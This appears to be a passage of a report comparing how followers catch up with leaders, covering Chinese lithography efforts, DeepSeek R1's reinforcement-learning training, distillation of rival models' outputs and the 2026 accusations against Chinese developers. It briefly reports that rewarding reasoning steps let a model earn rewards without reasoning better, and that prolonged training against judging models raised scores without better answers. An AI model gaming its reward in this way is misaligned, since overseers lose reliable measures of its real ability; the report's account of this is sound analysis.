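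The design is close to ASML's NXT:1950i, introduced in about 2008. Reports say the Chinese machine can reach 7 nm, and in theory 5 nm, by multipatterning. That seems optimistic, because ASML didn't sell a machine suited to 7 nm until 2015. *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative*, in Tom's Hardware, predicts that anything below 10 nm would take redesigned machines and several more years.

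### German lenses in a Chinese machine

Yuliangsheng reportedly uses Zeiss lenses. Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and the newspaper's sources thought the lenses might be second-hand. A copier can learn a lot from a machine that uses second-hand lenses, but there are too few of these lenses to build hundreds of machines. Some of the prototypes also have foreign light sources, and many critical components still come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware.

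Huawei is investing in Chinese companies that could make replacements for these parts. One makes precision optics, and another, RSLaser, has supplied light sources for SMEE's older machines. Huawei also persuades chip factories to try these companies' products. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein called this a project management role and said that the work needs "a central orchestrating power" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Tupolev had the same need in 1945, when Stalin made Tupolev's technical decisions binding on every ministry. The heads of several leading Chinese chip companies seem to agree with the analyst. In March 2026 they described the country's toolmakers as "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked the government to consolidate them.

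SMEE has announced a new generation of lithography machines. It says that more than 90 per cent of the key components in the machines for the main production line are Chinese, and that these machines are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Langdao Silex gave the same percentage for its light source. Such figures are hard to interpret because the remaining components may include those that are hardest to make, and a machine can't print anything if it lacks an essential part such as the lens.

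### Sooner than expected, and far from production

The prototype arrived earlier than many people expected. In April 2025, when it was already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that it could be done and only the timing was in doubt. He thought the machine would be meaningful progress if its light source was powerful, reliable and clean enough, but nobody has published evidence that the Shenzhen machine meets those conditions.

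Chinese engineers also have advantages that ASML lacked. They can read decades of published research, and their suppliers don't have to wait for a business case before investing. Hackers have broken into ASML several times, though it is unclear how much they learned. AI may also help write the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine runs on, but engineers will still have to test mirrors and materials physically.

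In September 2026 the bank UBS expected Chinese immersion machines to be in high-volume production within two to five years and thought Chinese EUV machines were unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS judged that China's capabilities were about level with ASML's in 2004.

AI Futures Project based its estimates on how long ASML took from a comparable stage. It expects large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s and 5 nm production on Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. Its later date for immersion does not necessarily contradict UBS's, because a machine can be in volume production for 28 nm chips long before it is good enough for 7 nm.

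The insiders' date of 2030 also fits with these forecasts, because it refers to the first working chips and not to commercial production.

| Stage | ASML | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype EUV machine | 2006 | 2025 |
| First chips made on it | 2008 | 2028 (official target) or 2030 (insiders) |
| Commercial chips | 2019 | 2037 to 2039 (forecast from the prototype) |

ASML needed eleven years to get from test chips to commercial ones. If China also took eleven, it would have commercial chips between 2039 and 2041. If it took 70 per cent as long, like the average copier in Mansfield's study, it would have them between about 2036 and 2038. These estimates assume that China will meet the same obstacles as ASML in roughly the same order. It could be faster if it avoids ASML's mistakes, or slower if it has to develop a replacement for Zeiss, which ASML could rely on from the start.

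China might also accept slow, loss-making machines that ASML could never have sold, because its government wants chips that do not depend on foreign suppliers. A country can similarly make do with crude atomic bombs, but it needs only a few of them, compared with millions of chips. AI Futures Project thinks that Chinese demand could exceed 100 EUV machines a year, mainly for AI chips. ASML shipped its hundredth EUV machine in December 2020, more than 14 years after its first prototypes.

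## Matching released AI models, 2022 to 2025

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could type in questions, but the company kept the model's weights private. Outside developers therefore couldn't take it apart the way Tupolev's engineers took apart a B-29. They still matched ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 on standard tests in less than two years, and came close to o1, the first of a new kind of model, in four months.

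### GPT-4 and its missing details

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that the model was a Transformer, a design Google researchers had published in 2017. It also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on public and licensed data to predict the next fragment of text, then refined it by reinforcement learning based on human judgements. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the model's size, the hardware, the amount of compute, the make-up of the data and the details of the training method.

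OpenAI also showed that it had predicted part of GPT-4's performance in advance. A model's prediction error, L, falls as training compute, C, grows, roughly as L = aCᵇ + c, where b is negative. OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. This was encouraging for a follower because it suggested that known methods would produce better models when used with far more compute. But OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so the graph did not show how much compute a follower would need.

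On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had scored 70.0, and the best rival language model tested in a similar way had scored 70.7. In later tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.3 and DeepSeek's own V3, released that December, scored 88.5. By this measure, Anthropic had matched GPT-4 within 19 months of its release and DeepSeek within 21. These are upper limits, because DeepSeek tested only a few models and others may have matched GPT-4 sooner. The test conditions also differed, since OpenAI gave GPT-4 five worked examples with each question, while DeepSeek told the models to think step by step.

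*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more consistent comparison for open-weight models. It averages scores on four tests of the period, counting the best result on each as 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI sold to developers, scored 75.7, while Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023. Meta closed this gap in July 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's launch, with Llama 3.1 405B. That model scored 86, so a weaker one could have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. In December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, just below the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months before.

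Developers trying to match GPT-4 had a fairly steady target in this period because, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, OpenAI designed later versions to be cheaper and faster rather than more capable. Release dates also make the lag behind GPT-4 look shorter than it was, because OpenAI had finished training the model 218 days before releasing it.

### Cheap imitations of ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups tried a shortcut, training small open-weight models further on ChatGPT's answers. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry began to think that the leading companies would soon lose their advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Most of them had helped to build Koala, another such model.

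The researchers did not need to query ChatGPT for most of their data because users had already posted their conversations online. They collected about 50,000 dialogues from one website and smaller sets from other sources. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters (weights) on up to 150 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) from this data. About 70 paid raters then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which.

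The raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests with known answers, imitation improved the models' scores little or not at all, and sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. The largest imitator scored 20 per cent before imitation and 15 per cent after.

The imitators had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original small model also used a list 13 per cent of the time and the imitator 81 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. Nearly all the imitator's answers also had an authoritative tone, which made mistakes harder for raters without expert knowledge to notice. Gudibande and colleagues found the same pattern when they used GPT-4 as a judge. They had left coding questions out of the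 human comparison because the raters could not check the answers reliably.

Their explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from the first stage of training, which uses about a thousand times as much text as the imitators received. A little further training mainly teaches the model how to present what it already knows. If the new answers contain facts the model doesn't know, it may learn to guess.

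Imitation worked better on a narrow task. The researchers asked ChatGPT to write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions and trained the same models on them. The largest model's score rose from 20 to 27 per cent, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that followers should build better base models, the models produced by the first stage of training. They acknowledged that their data collection was simple and that better methods might work. Their largest model was also small, so the study was stronger evidence against the cheap imitations of 2023 than against imitation in general.

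### What OpenAI revealed about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in that year's AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with one attempt at each, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave followers a good idea of where to look. The company said that it had trained the model by large-scale reinforcement learning, and that o1 improved steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem. It published some examples of the reasoning and described how o1 had learned to notice mistakes and try a different approach. It did not say which problems it had used, how it had scored the answers or how much compute the training had taken.

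Customers saw only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the rest, including "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison took that phrase to mean that the company wanted to stop rivals from training on the hidden reasoning.

The general direction was already public. OpenAI had published research on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, and Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing work on giving models more time to think. DeepSeek had described the reinforcement learning method it would use for R1 months before o1 appeared. OpenAI's announcement of o1 then showed that this kind of training could produce a very large improvement.

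### Reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining how it trained the model. R1 later became the first large language model to pass peer review, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*.

Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek V3's base model. They first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions.

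1. The model received 32 questions with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises.
2. It wrote 16 attempts at each question, with its reasoning first and its answer after it.
3. A program compared the answer with the correct one, or ran the code on test cases. It gave a reward for a correct result and another for keeping to the required format.
4. The algorithm compared each attempt with the other 15 and adjusted the weights to make the better ones more likely.

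The algorithm scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Ignoring the reward for format, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, while the others earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it scores about +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

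A developer therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during 10,400 rounds of training, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its answers also grew longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had taught the model to go back over its work.

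DeepSeek had also tried two more elaborate methods without success. One was to reward individual steps of the reasoning, as in OpenAI's published research. But it was hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to earn rewards without reasoning better. The other was to search through possible continuations of the text, as Go programs search through possible moves, but there were far too many continuations. OpenAI's announcement had not ruled out either method, so DeepSeek had to find out by experiment that the simpler method worked better than both.

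### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and it wrote poorly on general subjects. To fix this, the team selected correct, readable solutions by R1-Zero, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural style. V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The team trained the base model on a few thousand of these examples and then applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.

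Next the team had this improved model solve many problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. They added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained the original base model on the combined set. In a last round of reinforcement learning, automatic checks graded the reasoning, and other AI models judged how helpful and harmless the answers were. The team used these judging models only for the final 400 steps, because longer training with them raised R1's scores without improving its answers.

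These stages mainly improved programming, following instructions and answering everyday requests. Scores for mathematics and factual recall changed little, and the science score fell. The score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 24.7 for R1-Zero to 87.6 for R1. The table compares both versions with a December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it could not easily access the model from mainland China.

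| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, per cent) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science, per cent) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair, per cent) | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall, per cent) | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* counts 11 tests with scores for both R1 and o1, of which o1 won six. Epoch AI still thought o1 was probably slightly better overall, because developers tend to publish tests on which their own models do well. R1 was furthest behind on factual recall, which SimpleQA measures. Reinforcement learning alone had raised the base model's SimpleQA score from 20.1 to 30.3, but even GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, scored 38.2. Much of the gap between R1 and o1 may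 therefore come from what each model learned in the first stage of training.

R1 also did well on problems it could not have seen in training, solving 75 per cent of the 2025 AIME, compared with 80 per cent for o1. But Cloutier and colleagues put it 12.1 points behind o1 on their own set of reasoning tests. They say R1 did not really match o1 until an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1 was announced. They also say nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, although it is easier to match a model's test scores than its usefulness.

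### A tenth of the compute, perhaps

DeepSeek reported in its paper that R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour. Before DeepSeek published this figure, Epoch AI had estimated $1 million. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or the base model, V3, whose first stage of training alone cost about $5.3 million. Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty was in getting a good base model.

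Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The R1 figure has a firm basis. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and R1's base model, V3, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations before the reasoning training. The o1 figure, which Epoch AI calls a "speculative guesstimate", depends on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later stages of training. If either assumption is wrong, the true ratio of o1's training compute to R1's could be far from ten.

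Part of the saving came from DeepSeek's own improvements in efficiency, not from following OpenAI. Meta's Llama 3 70B, an ordinary model, took about twice as much compute to train as V3 and did considerably worse on tests.

### OpenAI's accusation

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In a later version of the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues write that some web pages in V3's training data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that they had not added such answers on purpose.

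Those answers are unlikely to explain R1's reasoning. V3's base model was trained on data only up to July 2024, two months before o1's release, so the web pages could not have contained o1's output. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from customers. As a further check, the team applied reinforcement learning to a small mathematics model that Alibaba, another Chinese developer, had released in August 2024. Its AIME score rose to 22.3 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions.

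However, the statement about web pages covers only the first stage of training. R1's later stages reused some examples DeepSeek had written or collected for V3. OpenAI could therefore be right about some of DeepSeek's data even if DeepSeek worked out the reasoning method itself, as the R1-Zero experiment suggests.

### Teaching smaller models to reason

R1 also changed what imitation could achieve. Guo and colleagues trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on the 800,000 examples they had prepared for R1. These examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set in the 2023 study. Most included full reasoning, and the team had kept only solutions with a correct final answer.

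An Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME after this training. The same base model scored 47.0 per cent when the team instead gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. For a small model, copying a good reasoner was cheaper and more effective than repeating the process that had produced that reasoner.

Nvidia soon trained a reasoning model partly on R1's outputs, and Microsoft trained one on outputs from OpenAI's o3-mini, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. Nvidia's model scored about as well as R1 and o1, although its reinforcement learning took less than 1 per cent of the compute that Meta had used to train the original base model.

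These results are consistent with the 2023 study. The new imitators had better base models and far more data, and they improved most on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. On GPQA's science questions, it scored 33.8 per cent, well below GPT-4o's 49.9. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expects imitation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

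### AlphaFold 2 and the seven-month reproduction

An earlier case from biology shows how far a small team could get with a few hints. In late 2020, Google's DeepMind entered its AlphaFold 2 system in CASP, a competition in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 predicted them far better than earlier programs could.

A small group of academics set out to reproduce the result. They knew from what DeepMind had said that the system compared a protein with related ones, used attention (the Transformer's central mechanism) and produced the three-dimensional structure directly, but they did not have the detailed design or the training method. Their program, RoseTTAFold, appeared on 15 July 2021, within seven months of AlphaFold 2, as Epoch AI recounts. DeepMind published its full method the same day.

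On a measure where 100 per cent is a perfect match with the protein's real structure, the academics' RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2. Epoch AI read these scores off a published graph. The academics had come close, but their predictions were still about twice as far from perfect. They had used about half as much compute as DeepMind, on 64 graphics chips over four weeks, and nobody knows how much of the gap more compute would have closed. A good part of the gap was probably due to the details that DeepMind had withheld.

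### What helped the followers

All the followers had seen a public demonstration before they caught up. The value of seeing one is clearest for o1, because DeepSeek already had the reinforcement learning method and was building a strong base model. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of reasoning within about two weeks of the announcement. If this hearsay is true, a well-prepared laboratory needed little more than the news that the approach worked. Wiener's claim about the atomic bomb fits such a case much better than it fitted the bomb, because the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and chemical plants after it heard the news.

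Followers and leaders also shared a large body of published research. OpenAI built GPT-4 on Google's Transformer, and the academics who reproduced AlphaFold 2 could draw on years of work on attention. DeepSeek added to this research by publishing the method behind R1, including the attempts that failed, which laboratories usually don't publish.

Tests that anyone can run made it easier to find mistakes. A Soviet bomb designer had to wait years for one explosion, while DeepSeek's program checked millions of answers in a few weeks at most. DeepSeek used the same kind of automatic check both to train R1 and to test it. Where no such check exists, as with writing, progress is harder to measure, and raters can mistake a confident imitation for an equally capable model, as they did in 2023.

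The followers could also use general-purpose hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips and did most of R1's reasoning training on 512 of them in about 12 days. Nvidia sold such chips to many companies, so DeepSeek did not have to create an industry to make them. China's lithography engineers, by contrast, cannot buy the mirrors they need.

Meta had these advantages too, along with DeepSeek's published method, but Cloutier and colleagues describe its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, as a setback for open-weight models.

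## Training on a rival's outputs: the distillation dispute of 2026

Small groups, many of them academic, made the cheap imitations of ChatGPT in 2023. In 2026 American companies accused China's leading AI developers of using the same shortcut, known as distillation, on a far larger scale. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. By September three American government agencies were calling distillation the core of Chinese AI development. Some researchers who use distillation themselves think it contributes much less than the agencies claimed.

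A model's outputs are a little like a captured aircraft, since both let a rival study the finished product. The rival can collect as many outputs as it can pay for, while Tupolev had three bombers and took only one apart. But Tupolev's engineers could measure a wing panel and analyse its metal. Outputs, like a test flight, show performance but reveal very little about how the developer built the model.

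### Probabilities and text

A language model writes by assigning each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picking one. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2, while the student gives them 60, 30 and 10. The training algorithm measures the student's error as

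error = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for each word and qᵢ is the student's. The error here is 0.60. It would fall to its minimum, 0.38, if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's exactly, so the algorithm adjusts the student's weights in that direction. The student learns the right answer, and also that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne.

A customer of an online service sees only the word "Canberra". Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders therefore cannot use the original method. They could ask the same question 1,000 times and estimate Canberra's 90 per cent to within about two points. But a long piece of reasoning can easily contain 5,000 tokens, and repeating this for every token would take five million requests. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have covered fewer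 than three such answers.

Outsiders therefore use a simpler method.

1. They write or collect questions in the area they want to improve.
2. They send the questions to the teacher and save its answers, with the reasoning if they can get it.
3. They discard bad answers, using automatic checks where possible.
4. They train the student to predict the saved answers token by token, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

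Lambert prefers to call this training on synthetic data. He warns that it is harder than it sounds, because researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse.

The owner of a teacher model can distill it more effectively than a rival can. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that a teacher can give feedback on every token the student writes, while reinforcement learning gives one number for a whole attempt. One developer reported that this method produced better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the chip time. Anthropic can use it to make smaller versions of Claude, but a rival that receives only Claude's text cannot.

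### What the text carries

A follower can collect a teacher model's answers and sometimes the working behind them. It can also ask the teacher to grade its student model's attempts or invent new tasks. The working is especially valuable because the student may be able to use the steps on other problems, whereas a final answer teaches it only one fact. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives a similar reason for hiding its models' reasoning, which could help others reproduce what the models can do.

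The follower does not get the weights, the training method or the record of failed experiments. It gets little of the training data, though perhaps more than the teacher's owner would like. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), which is mainly about models reproducing their training data, argues that if a teacher can do this, some of that data will reach any student trained on its outputs.

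The title of Peter Wildeford's essay on these campaigns, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, is a little misleading, because a developer can distil a student model that imitates the teacher's behaviour without working out how the teacher was built. The closest earlier case is Ryad, whose designers reproduced the behaviour of IBM's computers with their own circuits. But IBM published a full list of the instructions its machines could execute. Nobody has such a list for Claude, so a student may match it on the questions its developer thought to ask and fail on others.

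### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies gained access through resellers and fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek mainly wanted Claude's reasoning and grading. Moonshot and MiniMax wanted its skill as an agent, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks, such as writing software, by using tools and reacting to the results.

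Anthropic said it had high confidence in naming the three companies, partly because technical records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check those records, but Wildeford says OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at about the same time. Just Security finds that OpenAI's disclosure to a congressional committee supports Anthropic's account of DeepSeek.

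Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was watching MiniMax's campaign. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had moved nearly half its requests to the new model. Tupolev could not switch to copying the B-29's successor in the same way when that bomber entered service.

Lambert estimated how much text the campaigns produced by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax together accounted for 16.4 million exchanges.

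16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

He rounded this to between 150 and 400 billion. For comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he had helped build, contained 20 billion tokens, and he thought it would be very reasonable to make such a dataset ten times larger. The Claude data could therefore "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. But even 410 billion tokens would be less than 3 per cent of what DeepSeek used in the first stage of training V3.

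The amount of useful text may be well below Lambert's estimate. Much of an exchange with a coding agent is files and error messages that the model reads, and a student model doesn't need to learn to write those. A careful follower would also discard many of the answers.

Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He is probably right, but the number of examples is a poor guide to their value. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, a controlled study from 2026, found that training on fewer than 920 examples noticeably improved a base model's reasoning. The distilled model also did better than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. After distillation, it used more logical connectors and looked at problems from several angles. The imitation models of 2023 also picked up their teacher's style and gained little from it,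 but these reasoning habits can help a model reach the right answer.

### What R1's students retained

DeepSeek's experiment remains one of the best sources on what a student model can learn from its teacher, because the company published scores for both. Epoch AI compares the teacher, R1, with four students built on Alibaba's Qwen models. MATH is a set of competition problems that are generally easier than AIME's.

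| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME. Its GPQA score overstates its ability, because the test offers four choices and random guessing would score about 25 per cent. A follower that published only the MATH scores could make a very small student look almost as good as its teacher.

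DeepSeek's paper describes this experiment as ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, although Epoch AI says it used the teacher's full probabilities. An outsider could do the fine-tuning the paper describes with any teacher whose reasoning it could read.

Epoch AI estimated how much compute distillation saves by working out how much more first-stage training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same scores. It would have needed several times more for GPQA and hundreds of times more, or beyond, for MATH. Epoch AI distrusted such a large difference between two tests and looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled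 from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the small models do much worse on some tests, especially of factual knowledge.

From this, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Epoch AI admits the evidence is thin, because one comparison measures tokens and another parameters, and neither converts easily into compute. The Olmo and OpenAI developers also had more access to their teacher models than a rival would have to Claude, so a several-fold saving is a generous estimate for a rival.

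Smaller controlled studies give mixed results. *Probing to Refine* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on outputs from Google's private Gemini 1.5 Pro and, separately, on outputs from Meta's open-weight Llama 3. The two versions' results typically differed by only 1 or 2 per cent. An open-weight model may therefore be almost as good as a private one for training a small model. A company trying to match the best models has fewer alternatives, because it needs outputs from a model better than its own.

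Agent work, which Moonshot and MiniMax wanted most, may be harder to distill. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a student model with 8 billion parameters learned from a larger model's successful work on software. The average number of tasks it solved rose from 20 to 23 out of 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The student did worse when trained on all the teacher's actions than when trained only on the teacher's file edits. The study used little data, so a company with millions of exchanges might do much better.

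### Why a student still has to practise

Lambert doubts the importance of distillation mainly because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which has to use the model's own attempts. A student model might never have written anything like Claude's attempts, so they are little help in deciding which of the student's habits to strengthen. Generating the student's own attempts takes most of the computation in this training, so a follower cannot avoid that computation by buying text from a rival.

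Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that distillation matters in supervised fine-tuning and in the stage just before it, but that Chinese companies do not use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning. According to the paper, they could not afford to, and models that grade other models' work are unreliable.

But distillation can make the later reinforcement learning more efficient, because a model learns only from questions that it sometimes gets right. If it answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, it has a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one success in the 16 attempts that DeepSeek's method allows (1 − 0.999¹⁶). If a few worked examples raise its success rate to 5 per cent, that chance rises to 56 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁶), so it can learn from 35 times as many questions. The follower still has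 to run the training, but much less of it is wasted.

R1-Zero showed that a strong base model can make this start without a teacher, at least in mathematics. A teacher should be more useful where the student rarely succeeds alone, or where nobody has yet collected good examples. Lambert likewise expects the largest gains for followers that have not built their own training process.

Distillation also lets a follower benefit from another company's chips. Lambert argues that Chinese companies with money but not enough chips can buy outputs instead of generating the data themselves. Anthropic says that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips, and that this is a reason to restrict access to those chips. Both can be right, because the teacher model generates its text on Anthropic's chips and the follower then uses its own chips to train the student model.

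### Larger numbers after February

In June Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) made similar accusations in September against seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five of them.

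| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February total of 150,000 exchanges in a little over four hours. Lambert's description of DeepSeek's use as very small fits the February total but not the July rate.

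Multiplying these totals by 25,000 tokens would not give the amount of training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly used Claude to answer some of their customers' requests and saved at least part of this traffic for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to develop infrastructure and environments for reinforcement learning, and that SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Tupolev's engineers could copy the B-29, but it could not do engineering work for them. Such help would speed up a follower's work even if the follower never trained a model on Claude's output.

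On 30 September OpenAI reported that a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning had begun in early July. It linked the central group of accounts to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

### Washington's case

In February, Anthropic claimed that Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The company competes with the developers it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips. It worries that rapid Chinese progress makes those controls look useless, so it has a reason to attribute that progress to distillation. In September, it added that its own research had found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, including gains in subjects the exchanges barely mentioned, such as biology. This is relevant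 evidence, but Anthropic gave no figures for the gains.

The American government took up the issue in April. A White House memo accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. A House committee approved a bill against the theft of AI models the same week, and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad.

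The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published in September 2026. They name six companies and infer from the scale and sophistication of the companies' campaigns that distillation is the core of their work. The scale does show how much the companies wanted the outputs, but it doesn't show how much the outputs improved their models.

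The agencies also say that the $5.6 million DeepSeek gave as V3's training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. However, their list of the American models used for V3 and R1 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, in which case the list is not evidence of how DeepSeek made the originals.

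### Chinese replies

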